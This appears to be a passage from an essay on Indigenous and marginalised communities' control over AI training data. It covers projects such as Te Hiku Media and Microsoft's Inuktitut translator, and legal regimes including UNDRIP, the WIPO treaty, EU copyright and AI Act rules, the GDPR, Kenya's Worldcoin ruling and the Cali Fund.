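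Microsoft's work on Inuktitut, an Inuit language, is a good example of what such partnerships offer. In 2021 the company added Inuktitut to its translation software with the government of Nunavut, a Canadian territory where about 80 percent of people are Inuit. The government wanted to offer more public services in the language. Microsoft later added Inuinnaqtun, an endangered Inuit language, with help from a local heritage society, and in December 2024 it released a tool that reads text aloud.

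Spano and Zhang find the partnership promising but say it is unclear to what extent Inuit communities own the data or can decide what Microsoft does with it. The translator also makes mistakes, and improving it requires more data from Inuktitut speakers. Nunavut's government has an unusually high proportion of Indigenous staff, so a similar deal elsewhere might give Indigenous people even less influence.

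In an earlier Microsoft project, experts at the Pirurvik Centre, an Inuit cultural organisation, helped translate Windows and Office into Inuktitut from 2004 to 2009. They had to invent words for much of the technology. The work took so much of their time that the centre's co-founder, Gavin Nesbitt, said he would not "recommend it to a language that doesn't have spare capacity". They could have spent that time recording stories or doing other work to preserve the language. The finished software was never introduced on a large scale.

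Te Hiku also depends on outside technology. It trained its newer models with free software from the American chip company Nvidia. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, led the development of a synthetic voice in the Māori dialect of the Waikato and Maniapoto region. According to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026), the project gained momentum after Google unexpectedly offered funding with no restrictions, in an email that Keegan first suspected was a hoax.

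The project needed surprisingly little data, under eight hours of recordings according to Telkom University's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* says that a local authority on the language recorded thousands of sentences, and that the synthetic voice is hard to distinguish from her own. Keegan chose not to release the model publicly. He wants the three iwi the speaker belongs to, rather than the university, to become its guardians. A company in Wellington donated hosting and computing power for only a year.

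These communities have kept control of their data while accepting help from Google and Nvidia. Google attached no conditions, and Te Hiku can use Nvidia's software without giving Nvidia its recordings. But control is worth less if a project has to shut down when a donor loses interest. Neither project is independent of the existing industry, and a strict abolitionist could object to that. Still, both have changed who decides what happens to Māori voices, which is a large part of what decolonial critics ask for.

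Running AI also takes electricity, and the First Peoples' Cultural Council (FPCC, 2026) warns that rising demand can lead to Indigenous peoples losing land, as happened with hydroelectric dams in Quebec. This is an argument for small models, such as the one Te Hiku used for speech recognition, which has 120 million parameters, about a thirteenth as many as the largest version of Whisper.

### Data that universities have lost track of

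Te Hiku knows what is in its archive, but *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, August 2026) argues that New Zealand's universities don't know how much Māori data they hold because they have no way to track it. Neither the universities nor Māori can govern data that nobody can find. For example, a sociologist's interviews with a Māori community might still be on a university server years after the project ended and everyone involved had left.

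Brown and colleagues propose three remedies that depend on one another. Universities should catalogue Māori research data with notes on its origins and conditions of use. They should support Māori authority over decisions about the data, without claiming that authority for themselves. They should also maintain relationships with the communities throughout a project and afterwards, when the data may need to be returned or destroyed.

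The order matters because a catalogue without governance could make things worse by helping AI developers find the data. The proposal is conceptual, so it does not show what a catalogue would cost or how a university should choose between two iwi that both claim the same recordings. But it deals with a problem that licences for new datasets cannot solve, because researchers collected much of this data long before such licences existed.

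### Do communities end up with weaker tools?

The projects differ enormously in size, but size is not a reliable guide to how useful a dataset is for a particular community.

| Project | Speech collected | Who can use the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku | About 5,000 hours of training data | Projects that benefit Māori, on Te Hiku's terms | 10% of words wrong on its own Māori test |
| Esethu's isiXhosa dataset | 10 hours from 8 people | Researchers and African companies for free; other companies pay | Cut errors from 35.6% to 31.0% in a small test |
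| MAGES | 14 people | Researchers who first meet the project's leader | Used to model gender-diverse voices |
| Common Voice in English | 94,911 people | Anyone | Used to train and test speech software, but has no openly queer speakers |
| Whisper's training data | 680,000 hours, 1,381 of them in Māori | Only OpenAI, though anyone can use the model | A free transcriber for many languages |

Te Hiku had more than three times as many hours of audio as Whisper's Māori data, although some of Te Hiku's audio was in English. For a language like Māori, the speakers' own institutions may hold more good recordings than the open web does. Brookings' *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages* says that training on a narrower dataset can also make a model's output more accurate.

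Commercial tools have improved too. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* advertises software that gets 3.1 percent of Māori words wrong on FLEURS, a standard multilingual test. This figure isn't directly comparable to Te Hiku's 10 percent because the two come from very different tests.

In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues examined the Māori part of FLEURS, which consists of people reading translated Wikipedia sentences. They found only four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori poorly. The translations contained beginners' mistakes, and one described traffic as "heavy" with a word for physical or emotional weight. Te Hiku's own test includes native speakers born before 1930 and people who switch between Māori and English. A program could do very well on FLEURS and still perform poorly on recordings of older native speakers.

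Someone should run both programs on Te Hiku's test. The test's published results are from 2024, and a newer commercial program might well do better, even on the elders' speech. If so, the case for Te Hiku's software would depend more on control and on whether a distant company would bother to fix the "wh" problem.

Te Hiku has given up possible gains in accuracy on principle. According to a summary from Best of AI's *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, its staff greatly reduced Whisper's errors by training it further on Māori and New Zealand English, but said they would not use such a model in a product. A transcriber who only wants accuracy might disagree with that decision, and can still use Whisper.

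Chatbots are harder for communities to build than speech recognisers. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026), in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, report Keegan's view that an entirely Māori generative model would cost too much. He suggests instead giving existing models controlled access to Māori collections on servers that Māori govern. According to the IEEE Spectrum article (also quoted in Pam, 2026), ChatGPT already writes fluent Māori, in the standard form taught in schools. At a national festival in 2025, a Māori group performed a haka about AI that they had partly written with ChatGPT and then refined.

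The objection that community governance leads to weaker tools is therefore strongest for chatbots and very small groups, and weakest for speech recognition in a language whose speakers have a large archive and public money. But Common Voice's lack of openly queer speakers suggests that open collection would not necessarily help small groups either. MAGES attracted 14 such speakers, probably because its organisers offered them some protection.

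### Who writes the success stories

Most of the evidence about these projects comes from people involved in them. Te Hiku's staff wrote the papers on its speech recogniser and told the organisation's history in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*. The designers of the Esethu licence wrote the paper that recommends it, and Nvidia's account of Te Hiku advertises Nvidia's software. Even basic figures vary. Sapignoli and Hudson say Te Hiku's archive holds more than 1,000 hours of native speakers' speech, while the ITU, a United Nations agency, gives 3,500.

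Insiders can be candid about their projects' problems. Te Hiku's engineers described how their model broke, and Hudson, who led one of the projects in his article, acknowledges that his team had hoped to explore something new and instead had to adapt existing technology. But a project that runs out of money after recording 20 hours will rarely have anyone left to write a paper about it. Sapignoli and Hudson say there are still few Indigenous-led AI projects. They cite a review that found 53 papers on Indigenous knowledge and AI from 2013 to 2023, only six of them led by Indigenous researchers.

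A better study would list every community dataset funded in a particular year and check five years later which ones people still used. Until someone does that, the known cases show that community governance can work, but not how often it does. Te Hiku will soon be tested, because government funding for its language platform began in 2020 and was to last seven years.

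## What laws, courts and standards have accepted

A community that governs its own data still needs the law when somebody copies the data without permission. How much protection it gets depends on the type of rule. A treaty binds the states that join it, and a statute binds people and companies within its jurisdiction. A technical standard binds nobody until a contract, funder or regulator requires it. Critics have won some court cases about individual consent, but their demand for collective control appears mostly in declarations and voluntary standards.

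### Collective rights in Indigenous data and knowledge

Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their traditional knowledge, oral traditions and genetic resources. Under Article 11, states must provide redress when someone takes Indigenous peoples' cultural or intellectual property without their free, prior and informed consent. Recorded stories in a training dataset seem to fall under both articles. However, the declaration is not a treaty, and no international court enforces it, though national parliaments can give it legal force. Canada passed an act in 2021 that requires the federal government to bring Canadian law into line with the declaration, but the act places no direct duty on AI companies.

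The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, adopted a treaty on genetic resources and traditional knowledge in May 2024. It was the first treaty from a committee that had existed for 24 years, according to ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026). The treaty will bind its members, but its scope is narrow. Patent applicants will have to disclose the origin of any genetic resource, such as a medicinal plant, that their invention is based on. If the invention is based on traditional knowledge about the resource, they will also have to name the people who provided that knowledge. The treaty does not require applicants to ask those people for permission or to pay them. A member state cannot cancel a patent just because the applicant failed to disclose the origin, unless the applicant intended to deceive.

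The treaty takes effect three months after fifteen states join (IP-Watch, *Intergovernmental Committee on Intellectual Property and Genetic Resources, Traditional Knowledge and Folklore*). The Dutch government's treaty database lists only Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru (Overheid.nl, *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge*). When Peru ratified in July 2026, WIPO (2026) announced that the treaty still did not have enough members to take effect. If states keep joining at the same pace, it would take effect in about 2032.

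Even then, it would not cover most of what a language model could learn from an Indigenous archive. The same committee is still negotiating over traditional knowledge more generally and over "traditional cultural expressions", which include songs and stories.

The newest text is a technical recommended practice on the *provenance* of Indigenous peoples' data, meaning where the data came from and what has happened to it since. IEEE (2025), an engineers' association that sets standards for technologies such as Wi-Fi, published it in November 2025. *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard* (Baker, 2025) reports that it applies to "data actors", which include algorithms and devices, but holds the people in charge of them responsible. GIDA's *IEEE Provenance* says it also covers historical collections, so New Zealand's universities could use it to label the Māori data they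 have lost track of.

Provenance records may also have commercial value. *Indigenous microorganisms and benefit sharing* describes a survey in which researchers divided up an imaginary budget. On average they would spend 2.5 percent of it on access to digital genetic data, and significantly more if the data came with clear provenance records.

An IEEE recommended practice is advisory, so a people has no claim under it if a developer leaves their recordings unlabelled. Stephanie Russo Carroll, who chaired the working group, told Baker that the practice gives Indigenous peoples "something to point to" and a basis for later policies. This seems fair, because a court can't protect a people's data if nobody can tell whose data it is.

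### Opt-outs and disclosure in the European Union

European Union law on AI training data is much more binding, but it mainly protects copyright holders. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for *text and data mining* (analysing it by computer), unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For works on the web, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations with lawful access may copy works to mine them for scientific research even if the rights holder objects.

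LAION has already benefited from these rules. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued it for copying one of his pictures from a stock-photo site whose terms forbade automated copying. A Hamburg court ruled against him in September 2024 because LAION was doing research, and an appeal court agreed in December 2025. It also found that a ban written in ordinary language was not machine-readable in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. By that reasoning, many of the website terms that Lee and colleagues counted as objections would not have stopped anyone in Germany from copying pictures at the time.

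Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks large companies to name the top 10 percent of web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied. A family blog would almost never appear on that list. The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but the Act gives a family whose blog was scraped no right to compensation.

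Copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, so the children in a school photo have no copyright to reserve. They have to rely on data protection law, where failing to object can also count as permission. In May 2025 an appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because Meta had given users a chance to object.

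Copyright holders can act together. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in favour of GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, and found that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine song lyrics its models had memorised. GEMA's members each own particular songs, but nobody owns a language in that way, and a traditional song whose author died centuries ago is normally not under copyright.

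### Iris scans in Kenya

Critics won their clearest victory in Nairobi. Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, gave people cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings ($50) for letting a device called the Orb scan their irises and faces. More than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of its launch there, about a quarter of its users worldwide, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from a Nairobi university.

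In June 2022 the regulator told Tools for Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin, to restrict its data processing. That September the company's lawyers replied by email that it would carry on. Five organisations, including the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, went to court in August 2023.

On 5 May 2025, the High Court of Kenya ruled against the companies behind Worldcoin in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*. Justice Aburili found that people's consent had not been free, specific or informed. Worldcoin had given vague explanations, and its local agents had often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. She also found that Worldcoin's tokens had lured "desperate and poor Kenyans". She ordered the companies to delete the biometric scans within seven days under the regulator's supervision.

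Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the regulator confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the ruling.

The judge wrote that people might feel they had to agree in order to get the reward, which is true of nearly all paid data collection. Read literally, her reasoning would also cast doubt on the consent of the isiXhosa speakers whom Rajab and colleagues paid for recordings. But the order forbids only consent induced by Worldcoin's cryptocurrency, and the fact that agents accepted terms for other people would probably have been enough to decide the case.

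The order also allows Worldcoin to resume scanning irises if it registers properly, assesses the risks and gets consent without offering its cryptocurrency. The order does not mention any software the companies may have trained on the scans.

The ruling gave no compensation to the people who had been scanned, and getting any from the regulator may be difficult. In November 2026 another Kenyan judge set aside an award of 1.25 million shillings (about $9,700) over a clinic's security camera because the clinic had not had a hearing. The judge also said that the Data Protection Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages, according to Rijo (2026), *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*.

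After the deletion, the Katiba Institute's director, Nora Mbagathi, said that Africans are treated as "an extractable data source". This is almost word for word the decolonial critique, but the judge ruled without it, relying on Kenya's constitutional right to privacy and its rules on consent. Under the Data Protection Act, only an individual whose data is at stake can complain to the regulator. The five organisations could sue only because Kenya's constitution lets people bring cases on behalf of others.

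### Data about sexuality and gender identity

European law protects data about sexual orientation more explicitly than data about gender identity. The GDPR forbids organisations to process data about someone's sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Gender identity is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data. Norway, which also applies the GDPR, fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. Its regulator reasoned that merely using Grindr indicates something about a person's sexual orientation.

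The EU's Court of Justice has partly filled the gap with the GDPR's general rules. The French railway company SNCF required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying tickets online, and Mousse, an anti-discrimination association, objected. In January 2025 the court ruled that a railway does not need to know a customer's title to sell a ticket. The ruling is close to Waldman's proposal that an institution should ask about gender only when it needs the answer.

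Two months later the court considered the case of an Iranian refugee in Hungary, a transgender man whom officials had registered as female. It ruled that authorities must correct inaccurate data about a person's gender identity and cannot demand proof of surgery first. A right like this might have helped Toby P. in Colorado, although he would still have had to exercise it separately for each database.

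These rulings bind public and private organisations that hold personal data. Individuals can complain to a regulator, go to court and claim compensation. But a right to correct the gender in a record is still based on the assumption that the record should contain one, which queer critics question most.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has gone further in one respect by banning AI systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer an individual's sexual orientation. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to 7 percent of their worldwide turnover. A program that picks out gay men by their voices is therefore illegal in the EU. The ban does not mention gender identity, so it may not cover a program that picks out transgender speakers. It also exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so it would not necessarily stop a developer from sorting a collection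 of faces by apparent sexual orientation.

Protection elsewhere is uneven. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but a few states, including Oregon, list a person's "status as transgender or nonbinary" as sensitive data. Only Oregon's attorney general can enforce its law. Kenya's Data Protection Act treats sexual orientation as sensitive, but gay sex is a crime there, so a data worker who complained that his employer had revealed his orientation might give the state evidence against himself.

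### Permission and a share of the gains

Biodiversity law offers a model that starts with countries and communities instead of individuals. Under *access and benefit-sharing*, anyone who wants to use a resource first gets permission and then gives the provider a share of what they gain. The Convention on Biological Diversity introduced the idea in 1992, and the Nagoya Protocol of 2010 set out how it should work. A drug company that wants to study a plant may need the consent of the country where it grows, and the two agree on terms such as a royalty. The United States is not a party to the protocol, which has 142 parties according to *The Role of Nucleotide Sequencing in Natural Product Drug Discovery*.

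Consent is necessary only where national law requires it. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a review of such laws, notes that national governments have the authority to decide on access. A community's power to refuse therefore depends largely on its own government.

Digital copies created a second problem that closely resembles web scraping. Once a laboratory puts a plant's genetic sequence in an open database, a company can use the sequence without needing the plant itself. Many countries saw this as a loophole, according to *How can biological databases support the new UN mechanism for benefit-sharing*. Governments responded by setting up the Cali Fund in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024).

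Larger companies that profit from genetic sequences "should" pay the fund 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue. The listed industries include AI services related to this data. At least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities, subject to national law. An AI company with $1 billion in revenue and $50 million in profit would contribute $500,000 at the profit rate or $1 million at the revenue rate. A company that makes a loss would contribute nothing at the profit rate, even if its models depended entirely on such data.

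Companies have hardly paid. Two years later, the fund was "nearly empty", according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), which reports from the UN biodiversity summit in Armenia. The summit's president had proposed a draft decision, again titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, which kept the suggested rates and left it to a later meeting to decide which companies should pay. It would also have let the fund's committee start distributing money before governments agreed on a permanent formula, but only once the fund held $150 million.

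Schulz and Loewen-Colón (2026), in *Preventing AI Extractivism*, argue for governing AI data by combining access and benefit-sharing with Indigenous data justice. Such a scheme could require a company to get the people's permission before training a speech recogniser on the invented archive of 1,000 recordings, and then to pay them a share of its income from the product. The people could then negotiate over their language as a whole, which no single speaker can do.

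The history of biodiversity law suggests that if the national government decided who gets access, a ministry could agree on the speakers' behalf before they heard about it. If the recordings were already online, the company might never ask. A central fund would at least collect money for data whose origins nobody can trace, but it would replace the right to refuse with a right to be paid. Companies that contribute to the Cali Fund receive a certificate, and for that year nobody can expect them to share more money for the data it covers, but a people that never wanted its data used gets no equivalent certificate to stop companies from using it.

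### Whom the law protects

*Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* identifies the split between personal and non-personal data as a main foundation of current data governance. The critics' collective claims fit this split badly. A recording of a woman's voice is personal data, but the grammar of her language and a map of a sacred site are not.

| Legal text | Whom it binds | Who can use it | What they can get |
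|---|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples | No company | Indigenous peoples, mostly as a political argument | Redress, if national law provides it |
| WIPO treaty (not yet in force) | Member states, and through them patent applicants | Mainly patent offices | Disclosure of origin |
| IEEE recommended practice | Nobody, unless a contract or funder requires it | Anyone who keeps data | A record of where data came from |
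| EU copyright rules | Anyone who copies protected works | Copyright holders | Court orders and damages |
| EU AI Act's training-data rules | Companies that offer general-purpose models | The European Commission | Fines and a public summary |
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | Individuals, and groups acting for them | Correction, deletion and compensation |
| Kenya's Data Protection Act | Organisations that handle personal data | Individuals | Deletion, with compensation from the regulator in doubt |
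| Cali Fund | Nobody | Governments and communities that apply | A share of voluntary payments |

If a company took the archive's recordings without asking, each speaker could object under a law like the GDPR, and the linguist who made the recordings might be able to sue. The people's council would generally have no claim of its own.

Kenya's Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expressions Act of 2016 lets communities stop others from exploiting their knowledge and cultural expressions without their prior informed consent. The Act was not written for AI training, and its protection ends at Kenya's borders. But it shows that lawmakers can define collective rights clearly enough for a statute, which companies might otherwise dispute.

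### Progress or borrowed language?

An optimist can point out that the critics' ideas have spread quickly. Under the decision that created the Cali Fund, operators of genetic databases are to take the CARE principles into account, five years after an Indigenous alliance approved them. The decision also gave representatives of Indigenous peoples and local communities the right to nominate 7 of the 26 experts who would design the formula for distributing the money. In September 2026 the United Nations (2026) warned on its website that AI risks "extracting data without consent". Most legal rights began as declarations that nobody could enforce. The Worldcoin ruling shows that an organised group can now get a powerful company's data destroyed.

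The same decision also allows a more pessimistic reading. In the preamble, governments note that in some world views "all natural genetic information belongs to Mother Earth", and in the next line they recall the sovereign rights of states over their natural resources. They mention the Indigenous idea, but only the states' claim affects who controls anything. De Souza and colleagues warn that academics are co-opting the decolonial agenda, and governments may be doing so too.

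De Souza and colleagues also think data law can itself be colonial. They criticise the *Brussels Effect*, in which other countries adopt the EU's rules, because it treats Western regulation as superior and ignores local conditions. The Worldcoin ruling complicates their criticism, because the judge used European court decisions on consent to protect Kenyans from an American company. But the borrowed law also brought with it the European approach of treating data as a matter for individuals.

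Optimism seems justified about individual consent and unnecessary questions on gender, where people have won enforceable rulings. There is a better case for pessimism about collective authority. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, wants Indigenous peoples to decide "whether, how, or on what terms" others use their lands, data and knowledge. The Cali Fund and the IEEE practice deal mostly with the terms of use, and neither lets a people refuse that use.
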